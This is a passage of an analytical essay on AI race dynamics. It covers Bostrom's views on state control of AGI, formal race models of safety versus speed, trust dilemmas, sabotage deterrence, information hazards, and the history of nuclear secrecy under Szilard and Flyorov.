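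A race between states could turn violent. A country that is losing a winner-takes-all contest may prefer a desperate attack to waiting for defeat. The leading country can foresee this and may attack first. Bostrom doubted that a country could count on a surgical strike against a rival's AI project, since the strike might start a larger war and the rival could have taken precautions.

Bostrom, though, thought most of the expected harm from competition came from developers taking fewer precautions, not from violence, and companies and universities could do that without governments. So a state takeover is not obviously worse than leaving development to them. If a government merged five competing domestic laboratories, there would be fewer competitors, which by his reasoning makes a race safer. But the merger could also alarm foreign governments that had ignored the five laboratories. Which effect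 is larger depends on whether those governments were going to enter the race anyway.

Bostrom's preferred remedy was collaboration. It would give developers less reason to hurry, leave more money for safety, prevent fighting and let researchers share ideas about control. It would also tend to spread the benefits more widely, which he thought fairness required because a project that builds superintelligence endangers everyone, including people who never agreed to it. He also argued that self-interest favored sharing, because the resources at stake would be so vast that most people should prefer a guaranteed share to a small chance of getting everything. Anyone sure of a share would also have less reason to fight over who comes first.

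He admitted that this does not work for people who care about their rank, since no amount of wealth can put everyone at the top. This exception is a problem for a theory about states, because even if a finance ministry welcomed a guaranteed share of an enormous fortune, a defence ministry would still care whether a rival state's share was bigger.

Trust is another difficulty, because a member of a joint project on superintelligence could use what it learned in a secret programme at home. Countries have built a space station and a particle collider together, mainly to share the costs, but superintelligence would have enormous security implications. At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share the technology of his planned missile defence with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, saying that the Americans would not even share their milking machines. Allies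 find it easier to trust each other, but not always. During the Second World War, the United States worked on the atomic bomb with Britain and Canada but hid it from the Soviet Union, which was also an ally.

Because of these risks, the joint project Bostrom imagined would look little like ordinary academic science. It might have to isolate its scientists physically and let them communicate with the outside world only through a single vetted channel. This would avoid a race but keep the secrecy and state control, so people who object to those in themselves would dislike his solution nearly as much as the problem, though it might be welcome to anyone worried only about racing.

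Countries should agree early, before any of them knows who will win, because a clear favourite has little reason to share. But Bostrom thought a formal worldwide agreement would be hard to reach until many more people recognised the prospect of superintelligence and there was a visible way to build it. Early collaboration might even speed up the technology. For now he proposed only a moral norm that superintelligence should be developed for the benefit of all humanity. A company could adopt it cheaply by promising to share any annual profits above, say, a trillion dollars. States could make a similar promise that would apply if their economy grew to more than 90 per cent of the world's output.

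Bostrom wrote that international coordination is more likely if people widely appreciate the significance of an intelligence explosion ahead of time. But in his account, the same appreciation prompts intelligence agencies to act once eminent scientists share it and think the event is close. Publicity therefore makes both a treaty and a government takeover of the project more likely, a tension he did not resolve. Which outcome it favors depends partly on how much governments already trust one another.

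### What Bostrom advised

Bostrom comes closest to giving advice about governments when he discusses where a small group can make a difference. He thought activists would probably find it harder to affect the outcome once states were actively involved. He saw their best opportunities in cases where the big players remained fairly oblivious, or where early efforts influenced "whether, when, which, or with what attitude big players enter the game". Activists might therefore focus their planning on these cases even if they thought the big players were more likely to end up in charge.

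The first half of this could reassure a reader who already wanted to avoid governments. The second half describes something that a well-judged approach to a government might achieve. Bostrom was discussing how activists should divide their effort between possible futures, not telling them to keep officials uninformed. A person can plan for a world in which governments aren't paying attention without trying to keep it that way.

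Bostrom also wrote that people in politics ignore, misunderstand or distort messages, or use them for their own purposes. Some strategists respond by playing on other people's biases instead of making an honest case. He called such reasoning second-guessing and saw a moral case for doing less of it, since it wastes effort and makes it harder for anyone to be believed. Keeping quiet about AGI because officials would draw the wrong lesson involves a similar guess about other people's irrationality, although silence deceives them less than a slanted message does. Bostrom still favored some secrecy. He wrote a 2011 paper on information hazards, the harm that true information can do, and in *Superintelligence* he urged AI projects to keep sensitive results from leaking.

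The final chapter, which sets out Bostrom's recommendations, does not directly advise people either to inform government officials or to avoid them. It recommends strategic analysis, a network of thoughtful donors, technical work on safety and better practices among AI researchers. The closest it comes to advice about governments is a hope that an opportunity might arise to make world politics more harmonious. Bostrom later dealt with government policy at length in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018).

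### Would a state really take over?

Some readers thought Bostrom expected far too much of governments. In *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (2023), Carrigan quoted the passage on monitoring and found it politically naive. He objected in particular to the assumption that technology firms were not already tied to the national security infrastructure.

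The charge is only partly fair, because Carrigan's quotation ends just before Bostrom's long list of reasons why officials might fail to understand what they were seeing. But Bostrom gave very few reasons why a government that did recognise a takeoff might be unable to seize the company. A large firm has lawyers, shareholders, friends in the legislature and offices abroad that could help it resist. Bostrom mentioned that industry lobbying could keep officials from seeing the danger, but he did not consider whether it could stop them from acting once they saw it.

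Close ties to a company make a state more likely to notice AGI and less likely to have to nationalise the company. An agency that already buys the company's software has a better chance of noticing what the company can do, and a contract may give the agency the technology while the company keeps the staff, the debts and the blame.

Goertzel (2015) read Bostrom as advocating heavy regulation, perhaps even restricting AI development to a small set of government-approved researchers. Goertzel, an AGI researcher who ran his own company, had reason to dislike the idea. But Bostrom's passage on nationalisation is a prediction. When he did recommend something to developers, he began with a voluntary norm and thought that law and treaty could come later. His isolated international project is closer to what Goertzel described, but Bostrom raised it as a form that collaboration might have to take,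 and he doubted that anyone could yet make it secure enough.

Whether a state would combine AGI development into a single project remains in dispute. One reason to do so is secrecy, since a government can guard one site more easily than several companies. Another is cost, if a single project can pool chips and researchers that competitors would otherwise divide. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter led by KatjaGrace (2014), the researcher Paul Christiano thought force was a real possibility. He considered it significantly more likely that others would confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than that the firm would get away with stealing the world's resources.

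However, a government has easier ways to get much of what it wants. It can control chip exports, require companies to guard their models against theft, and reserve the most dangerous uses for itself. Taking over a company might drive away the people who make it valuable, and if there is only one project, laboratories can't catch each other's mistakes. These arguments are strongest if progress is gradual, because an official who believes that a rival will reach superintelligence within the year may not worry much about losing staff.

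A second dispute concerns whether the winner would dominate for long. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast and surprising change in capability could give a decisive advantage, but without such a change he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional. Another participant argued that a team could dominate the world without outproducing it, by overcoming only a well-chosen part of it, such as the armed forces of the northern hemisphere. Christiano replied that a team with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if its productivity rose a thousandfold.

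Participants in Katja Grace's discussion also argued over whether the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in 1945. One thought it could. Another doubted it, since the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry to Germany only a few years earlier, and might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. Grace found American dominance plausible, but pointed out that the United States was already a large part of the world and that a small group would have had a much harder time. Her distinction is a reason to take nationalisation seriously, because an AI that might bring a start-up an enormous income might bring something closer to lasting control to a state that already has an army and a nuclear arsenal.

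More recent writing has focused on states. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 commentary, suggests that AI could bring military dominance through drone swarms, decisive cyber weapons or inventions not yet thought of, and that a strong enough system would presumably upend nuclear deterrence. MAIM stands for mutual assured AI malfunction, a proposal that rivals should deter a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage it. Such threats, if they work, keep any state from getting far enough ahead to make its lead permanent, but they could also fail and produce the kind of desperate attack that Bostrom feared.

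The commentary also describes an economic motive. If AI can do most or all work, the amount of computing a country can devote to running it becomes a main source of economic power, much as labour is today. A government could therefore reject Bostrom's argument for a decisive strategic advantage and still spend heavily on staying ahead.

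## How racing lowers safety in the formal models

The last claim in the chain is that developers cut safety work when they have to compete. Bostrom's discussion of races in *Superintelligence* drew on a model he had published a year earlier with Shulman and Stuart Armstrong, a colleague at FHI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumed that the first AI would be very powerful, and that a disaster would become more likely the more its makers skimped on precautions. It examined how much caution competing teams would keep.

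### The rules of the race

Each of *n* teams has a capability, a random number equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so

score = capability − safety

and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. A team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3. It loses to a weaker team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4.

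The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Only the winner's precautions count, so in this example the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent when the careful team loses.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors left out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

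The maximum capability *µ* sets how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team can gain at most one point by abandoning all precautions. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, that point rarely changes who wins. If they range from 0 to 0.1, it nearly always does, and teams take almost no precautions.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. Teams might reach it gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the others' cuts.

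### Two teams that know who is ahead

The case closest to an open contest between two countries has two teams that know each other's capabilities. Call the leader's advantage in capability *d*, and suppose it chooses safety level *s*. The follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level below *s* − *d*. Its AI would then work with a probability of just under *s* − *d*, so that is also the most it can expect from overtaking. If it stays behind, it gets 1 − *e* whenever the leader's AI works, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* on average. Staying behind is at least as good as overtaking if

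(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − *d*, or, rearranged, *s* ≤ *d*/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it chooses a safety level of *d*/*e*, or complete safety if *d*/*e* is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same lead gives a safety of 0.5 and a risk of 50 per cent. If the lead then grows to 0.4, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

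The follower loses in all these cases, but it causes the danger. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also gave the follower's choice as (1 − *e*) times the leader's safety level. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity (*e*) of 0.4, the follower chooses 0.3. Its score then equals the leader's, so the leader would lose if it were any more careful.

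Racing leaves both teams badly off. At an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader can expect a payoff of only 0.2 and the follower gets nothing. The leader would get 1 if the follower let it proceed safely, but the follower would still get nothing, so it has no reason to agree. If they built a safe AI together and each valued its half at 0.5, both would gain, which makes the collaboration Bostrom recommended attractive. Collaboration works only if a team that regards its rival's victory as a disaster does not see a shared victory the same way.

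### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also considered a version in which no team knows its own capability or any other team's. They thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, since organisations knew what money and staff they had but not how hard AI was to build.

With two such teams and capabilities between 0 and 1, a team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by about one point. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to the team. But half the time it would have won anyway, and then the cut only makes its own AI less safe. The gain and the loss balance when *s* × *e* = 1/2. At an enmity of 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent.

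If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take more risks. With the same numbers, a team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. Even the strongest possible team is then no safer than every team was when none knew any capabilities, and the overall risk rises to two-thirds. The risk is also two-thirds if all capabilities are public, because at an enmity of 1 the leader's safety equals its lead, and the average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1 is a third.

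The formulas give these risks of disaster for other values:

| Teams | Maximum capability | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the 2013 report's formulas, teams are always safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capabilities. More knowledge does not always increase the danger, although the abstract says it does. At an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 1, two teams are safer if both capabilities are public than if each team knows only its own. Public knowledge is dangerous when the leaders are close in capability, while private knowledge is dangerous when every team is weak. As the range of capabilities widens, the second situation becomes rare more quickly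 than the first.

Armstrong and colleagues thought outsiders could do little to change what teams know, and pointed out that keeping knowledge secret makes it harder to build trust. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which still cites the 2013 model, adds that racing is likely to promote secrecy and so make public debate about the risks harder.

### Adding a government to the model

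The finding that "information increases risk" has no bearing on whether to tell a government about AGI, though it is easy to read as support for keeping quiet. Information here means knowing who is ahead in a race that every team has already entered. All the teams know from the start that AGI is possible and important.

The model could treat a newly alerted government as an extra team. With capabilities between 0 and 1 and an enmity of 1, going from two teams to three raises the risk from 50 to 67 per cent if no team knows any capability, and from 67 to 75 per cent if every team knows them all. But adding teams does not always raise the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range from 0 to 5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks in this case and a weak team seldom beats four others.

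A government could also take over existing teams, which could make the race more hostile. Suppose three American companies and one foreign company know each other's capabilities, and enmity is 0.5. The risk is about 61 per cent. If the American government merges the three domestic companies and nothing else changes, the risk falls to 42 per cent. But if enmity rises to 1 because the two remaining projects now belong to rival states, the risk is 67 per cent, slightly higher than before the merger. Bostrom left open whether a merger would help more than the alarm it caused abroad would hurt. In this example the alarm outweighs the benefit, but the numbers are invented.

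The calculation is also biased against the merger, because it draws the combined project's capability from the same range as any single company's. A merger that put the American project well ahead might be safer. At an enmity of 1, raising a known lead from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts the risk from 80 to 40 per cent. People who want one careful country to get far ahead and people who fear a race can therefore both use the model without getting the mathematics wrong.

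The model also leaves out governments that regulate the race instead of joining it. In a forum discussion from about 2017, *AI arms race*, a reader suggested adding a regulator, which could simply set a minimum safety level for both teams. With an enmity of 1, a lead of 0.2 and a minimum of 0.5, the follower can't go below 0.5, so the leader can choose 0.7 and still win, which lowers the risk from 80 to 30 per cent. But a national regulator can't impose a minimum on a foreign competitor.

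The same discussion includes an objection to the model's rule that safety always slows a team down. A team may need some kinds of safety just to make its system work in the real world. To the extent that this is true, a racing team has to take some precautions anyway, and the model overstates the danger. The model may also understate the danger, because the teams in it know exactly how much risk they are taking. A real government that thinks the danger is imaginary might take no precautions even with a comfortable lead.

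The 2013 model supports the fifth claim in the chain if safety slows a project down, coming first is worth a great deal, and the competitors are close in capability or hostile to each other. It does not address the first four claims. Its percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured a country's enmity or capability on the model's scales.

### Luck and the size of the lead

In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins. But research involves luck, and a weaker laboratory sometimes makes the discovery first. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose work Open Philanthropy helped to fund, replaced the certain win with a probability. If two states have scores *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first one wins with probability

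exp(*mk*₁) ÷ [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)].

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness, or how reliably the better score wins. A state ahead by 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time when *m* is 1, 77 per cent when it is 6, and 98 per cent when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the results for two teams with public information approach those of the 2013 model.

Luck makes the race safer for most of the values considered, since cutting corners is less tempting when it may not bring victory. It also changes the effect of information. When states can see each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but cut their precautions drastically if they are close together. In one example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness was above about 6. The 2013 report's "curse of too much information" therefore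 applies mainly to races in which a small lead almost guarantees victory.

The history of the atomic bomb suggests that decisiveness can rise as research advances. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American government was certain enough to forecast how long the work would take, and it increased spending enormously. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that unfounded hype about rapid and certain progress can add to the risk. In their model everyone knows the true value of *m*, but real officials have to guess, and may cut corners because they have been told victory is near.

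The paper's other historical cases are less convincing. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the American air force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than a thousand. The paper treats this as a state taking risks because it wrongly thought it was behind. The case does show that a mistaken belief about a rival can speed up a weapons programme, but the model is about precautions, and the number of missiles is little evidence of how carefully they were built.

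Another version of the model drops the rule that only the winner's safety matters. If the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, each state takes fewer precautions, because its own caution removes only part of the danger. This version is probably closer to AI development, where several companies run powerful systems before any of them has won. In a further variation, a democracy that minds disasters more than its autocratic rival still lowers its own safety in response to the rival's recklessness.

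The effect of a big lead also depends on what the trailing state can do. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, a bigger lead never makes the race more dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a trailing state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Emery-Xu and his co-authors cite a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap makes the race safer when enmity is low but more dangerous when it is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also identifies trailing as a cause of recklessness. If these results hold for states, helping one country get far ahead of a bitter enemy could make the enemy more reckless.

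All this assumes that the states are already racing. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledged this in their conclusion and suggested that a fuller model would let a state decide how much to spend. Some states might do best to stay out of the race, just as most countries have never tried to build nuclear weapons.

### Changing the prize

The models described so far treat the value of winning as fixed, but a government might be able to change it. In a model by the economists Wim Naudé and Nicola Dimitri, every team has to pay for research whether it wins or not, and only the most competitive teams enter. According to a plain account of their work republished by UNU-MERIT, a research institute in Maastricht, reducing the number of teams is therefore not the most urgent task. A few determined competitors can still race hard enough to neglect safety.

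They proposed that governments use public purchasing and taxes to make the contest less intense. A government could promise to buy a system that falls somewhat short of superintelligence, so that coming second also pays. It could also make safety a condition of its contracts and tax the winner according to how safe its AI was. For a dangerous system, the tax would be high enough to amount to nationalisation, so companies would take care for fear of losing their product to the state.

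The drawback of the second prize is that it reduces the losses from failure and so justifies more investment, which might bring the technology sooner or attract teams that would otherwise have stayed out. A tax on unsafe superintelligence is useful only if officials can tell whether a system is safe before it does harm.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds a windfall clause to the 2013 model. Under the clause, developers promise to share extremely large profits, much as Bostrom had suggested for companies. In the model, giving the losers a share has roughly the same effect as reducing enmity.

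Governments would have to run Naudé and Dimitri's scheme, so someone would first have to explain AGI to them. Naudé and Dimitri write that one country or region could in theory bear the cost alone and everyone would benefit. In practice, a country that taxed its own developers heavily might worry that a rival that didn't would win the race.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Many writers describe an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In the version modeled in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), a state that pauses for safety immediately loses power relative to its rival, while the danger from a misaligned AI comes later, so both sides reduce safety to the lowest workable level. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents the same dilemma as its opponents' view and rejects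 it, arguing that racing makes the other side more likely to race and may bring smaller benefits than people think.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that would justify racing to superintelligence also imply that racing endangers the state that does it. A state has reason to race only if the first country to build superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage, and if states are rational and know this. But nuclear-armed rivals would then see the project as a threat to their survival and might attack it. Superintelligence would also have to improve extremely fast to overwhelm every army before others caught up, and its makers would be most likely to lose control during such rapid improvement. Even if they kept control, a handful of people would hold a weapon stronger than the rest of their own country, which is hard to reconcile with democracy.

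For these reasons, Katzke and Futerman preferred to call the situation a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table lists the column player's payoff first.) A state does better by racing only if its rival races. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that threshold would rise to one in two.

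This makes imperfect inspection good enough for a treaty, provided that restraint is worth far more than racing. Katzke and Futerman thought inspection would be fairly easy, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres visible to satellites. They admitted this could change if developers learned to spread the work over many smaller sites or use much less computing power. A treaty on AI in general would be much harder to enforce, since military and civilian systems look alike and inspectors might learn too many secrets.

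Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma can depend on how likely a disaster is, as the payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* show. Two players who are always safe get 59 each. If one is always unsafe and the other always safe, the unsafe player gets 121.6 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster, and the safe player gets 5.4. If both are unsafe, each gets 68 multiplied by that chance.

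If the risk of disaster is 30 per cent, an unsafe player gets about 85 against a safe one and 48 against another unsafe one. Being unsafe pays more in both cases, although two safe players would get 59 each, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. At a risk of 60 per cent, an unsafe player gets only about 49 against a safe one, so two safe players have no reason to become unsafe. But a safe player facing an unsafe one still does better by being unsafe too, which makes this a trust dilemma. The game switches from the first kind to the second at a risk of about 51.5 per cent. Above about 92 per cent, the only stable outcome is for both players to be safe.

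Those thresholds come from one artificial game, but they help explain why people disagree about the dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on governments believing that racing is very dangerous to them. But in one of their examples, a state that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence will still build it if it sees a 20 per cent chance that its rival will otherwise build one.

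The players also need to see what their rivals are doing. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a high enough risk of disaster makes companies willing to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they cannot observe each other properly, they fall into a war of attrition. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) takes up Dario Amodei's call that September to slow the development of AI. In its model, two companies choose their speed at every moment. Under some conditions, when the two are tied, the only equilibrium is for both to race for ever. Faster safety research, greater danger and more concern for the future favour slowing down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) considers states that either pause completely or race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium.

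Katzke and Futerman also wrote that a state has no motive to race for superintelligence if it is unaware of the technology's military importance. That is a reason to keep the state unaware, but their argument for restraint works only if the state also knows the dangers.

### Sabotage instead of racing

The follower in the 2013 model can only cut its precautions or accept defeat. A real state could also try to sabotage the leader's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) expected states to do so, and based its idea of mutual assured AI malfunction on that expectation. Rivals have reason to stop the project before it finishes, because it threatens their survival whether or not the leader keeps control of its AI.

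Under the 2013 payoffs, sabotage would be most tempting when enmity is highest, which is also when racing is most dangerous. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, a follower that accepts defeat can expect a payoff of 0.3, which it might not want to risk by attacking. At an enmity of 1 it can expect nothing, so any attack with a positive expected payoff is worth trying.

Hendrycks and colleagues described a series of escalating actions, from spying and covert tampering to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. They compared the covert methods with Stuxnet, the computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment programme. Burying a data centre for protection could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. They thought the threat of sabotage would be enough to postpone superintelligence without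 a long treaty negotiation.

They doubted that voluntary pauses would work, because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking. They expected each side to continue in secret if there was no way to verify a treaty. Katzke and Futerman were more hopeful about inspection, but also thought a rival might attack, and that fear of such a conflict might be enough to enforce an agreement.

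Deterrence of this kind has a weakness when the sabotage is covert. AI training is unpredictable enough that an attacker can pass off its interference as an ordinary technical failure. That helps the attacker avoid retaliation, but sabotage won't deter a government that blames its own engineers. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore wanted common knowledge that each side was ready to attack, clear rules about escalation, and enough openness to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

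The threat of sabotage restrains a race only if security agencies watch AI projects closely and understand what they might lead to. People who feared a race had hoped to avoid this kind of attention. Hendrycks and his co-authors also considered it futile to try to exclude governments, since states already see AI as a route to military dominance.

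## Whether a warning can start a race

The case for silence rests on the belief that a warning about AGI could lead a government to start a programme when it would otherwise have ignored the subject. People could still believe this around 2010. In 2025, Hendrycks and his co-authors could write as if official interest in AI were a settled fact.

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) described how sharing true information can increase a risk. Specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, can be dangerous. A general idea can be dangerous too, since the idea of making a bomb from nuclear fission may be all the guidance a capable developer needs. Bostrom also described a less obvious danger, the attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a potent idea increases the risk even though the idea is already in print.

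He explained that an adversary has to search among countless ways of doing harm and can't investigate them all. If defenders talk mostly about viruses, they suggest to the adversary that viruses are more promising than explosives. The more accurately defenders identify their own worst weakness, the more they help the adversary.

Suppose that one of fifty technologies will turn out to be decisive, and that a small group can investigate two of them. If it picks at random, it has a 4 per cent chance of investigating the right one, and a believable warning could raise that to nearly 100 per cent. A large state that can investigate forty already has an 80 per cent chance, so the same warning adds at most 20 percentage points. Attention hazards should therefore be worst with adversaries who can't search much for themselves, a description that wouldn't normally fit the United States or China. But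 governments don't pick at random. If all of a government's advisers consider AGI science fiction, it may investigate forty other technologies and never AGI.

Bostrom did not estimate how common or serious these harms were, but he thought the best response was often to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, because ignorance is frequently more dangerous than knowledge. Where the danger lies in knowing only part of the truth, he suggested providing more information. That advice suits AGI well if the worry is an official who has heard that it is powerful but not that it is hard to control. Bostrom also warned that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, since an adversary who discovers that someone is hiding an idea may infer that it is valuable. In the same paper, he wrote openly that an AGI surpassing human beings would be an existential risk.

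### Szilard tries secrecy and alarm

Leo Szilard, whom both Yudkowsky and Bostrom used as an example, feared the atomic bomb before almost anyone else had thought of it. In 1934 he patented the nuclear chain reaction and got the British government to keep the patent secret. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), he warned the government that the idea might lead to explosives thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs. Katja Grace studied Szilard's career for MIRI, looking for lessons about advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes her conclusions, which nobody had separately checked. She could not tell whether Szilard meant the patent to hide the idea or to interest the military, but concluded that it did neither.

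So the British government received a remarkably good warning about a decisive weapon and did nothing with it. It had an excuse, because the mechanisms Szilard was considering at the time would not have worked, and the leading British physicists also thought they wouldn't.

In January 1939, Szilard learned in New York that uranium fission had been discovered. He saw that if each fission released more than one neutron, a chain reaction might be possible. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was doing similar experiments, to warn that physicists might have to stop publishing. The French published their first results anyway. Szilard then persuaded the Columbia group to delay its papers, two prominent British physicists promised to support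 the plan, and a friend of Szilard's cabled Paris to ask the French to hold back further results.

The French refused. Joliot disliked secrecy in principle, and his group expected someone else to publish if they did not, which could cost them the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also doubted that papers passing privately between laboratories in four countries would stay out of German and Soviet hands. As far as they knew, the proposal came from two refugees on the fringes of the Columbia group. Fermi had written to Joliot two days after Szilard's letter without mentioning secrecy. Weart suggests that the French might have taken the plan more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Niels Bohr.

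By this time the idea of a nuclear explosive was public. On 24 February an American news agency, Science Service, had put out a story headlining the possibility of an explosive chain reaction. In April, a paper by Joliot's group added an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released. Grace concluded that this paper caused several powers to begin nuclear weapons programmes. If she was right, the danger came from a measurement rather than a warning. Physicists in each country could see what the estimate implied and tell their own governments.

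American physicists eventually stopped publishing, more than a year after Szilard's first attempt. They and their British colleagues withheld the findings that carbon would work in a reactor, that a reactor could make plutonium, and that it was possible to separate enough uranium-235 for a bomb. Grace thought that Szilard's efforts had probably slowed the German project, although it lagged so far behind for other reasons that the delay may not have mattered. This is decent evidence that silence can work when only a few people have the results. It is much weaker evidence for keeping quiet about AGI, since I. J. Good had published the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965.

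Szilard also helped to alert the government. The letter he drafted for Einstein to sign asked for money, uranium ore and better contact between the government and the physicists. Einstein (1939) told Roosevelt that the situation called for "watchfulness and, if necessary, quick action". The letter reached the president in October and succeeded in getting the government's attention. The new Advisory Committee on Uranium met the same month.

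It did not lead to a bomb programme, however. Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, points out that by early 1941 the uranium committee considered atomic bombs possible in theory but unlikely to be built soon. The push for a bomb came from Britain, where a similar committee, code-named MAUD, had found that one would be much easier to make than the Americans thought. MAUD sent the physicist Mark Oliphant to the United States to make sure they understood. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, then took the work away from the uranium committee and sped it up. Grace also doubted that the uranium committee had caused the later acceleration.

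Wellerstein notes that nobody can rerun history without the letter. Perhaps Bush moved faster in 1941 because a committee already existed for him to take over. But the order of events suggests that a warning can draw officials' attention to a technology without convincing them that it is worth much money. In this case, officials spent heavily after scientists showed them calculations that the bomb would work.

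### Flyorov reads the missing papers

The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) is the usual example of how silence can alert a rival. In 1940 he and a colleague discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. When Germany invaded in 1941, Soviet physicists turned to war work and research on fission stopped. Flyorov kept arguing that it should resume. Then he noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear physics, correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942.

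Flyorov warned that if the West got the bomb first, there would be "no time to decide who was guilty" of having abandoned the work. But the Nuclear Museum's short biography, *Georgy Flerov*, leaves open whether Stalin ever saw the letter. Soviet intelligence also knew far more than Flyorov did. By September 1941 a spy in London had confirmed that Britain had decided to build a bomb, according to Carnegie Corporation (1995). Moscow also obtained a copy of the British MAUD report. According to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb, this intelligence and reports of a German project made Stalin think seriously about restarting research. Högselius and Klüppelberg, in *Bomb Geographies*, likewise trace the Kremlin's interest to secret reports on British and American work.

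Flyorov therefore learned from the silence in the journals something that his government had already learned by other means. He was already looking, and had been pressing for a Soviet programme before he noticed the silence, which gave him a better argument.

He could notice the missing papers because there had been papers before. American scientists made the change easier to notice. TIME reported that two national scientific bodies had publicly announced "voluntary censorship", and that the main physics journal was coming out half as often because there was so little left to print. An AI company that abruptly stopped publishing its best work would leave a similar gap, but a few dozen people who had never written to a government about AGI would not leave one by continuing not to write.

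Publicity had some effect in the Soviet Union as well. Carnegie Corporation says Soviet researchers learned of the American and German work from a 1940 article in the *New York Times*. George Vernadsky, a historian at Yale, mailed it to his father in Moscow, the geochemist Vladimir Vernadsky, who helped persuade the Academy of Sciences to set up a uranium commission that summer. This looks like an attention hazard, because Soviet physicists already knew about fission and learned from the article that others were taking it seriously.

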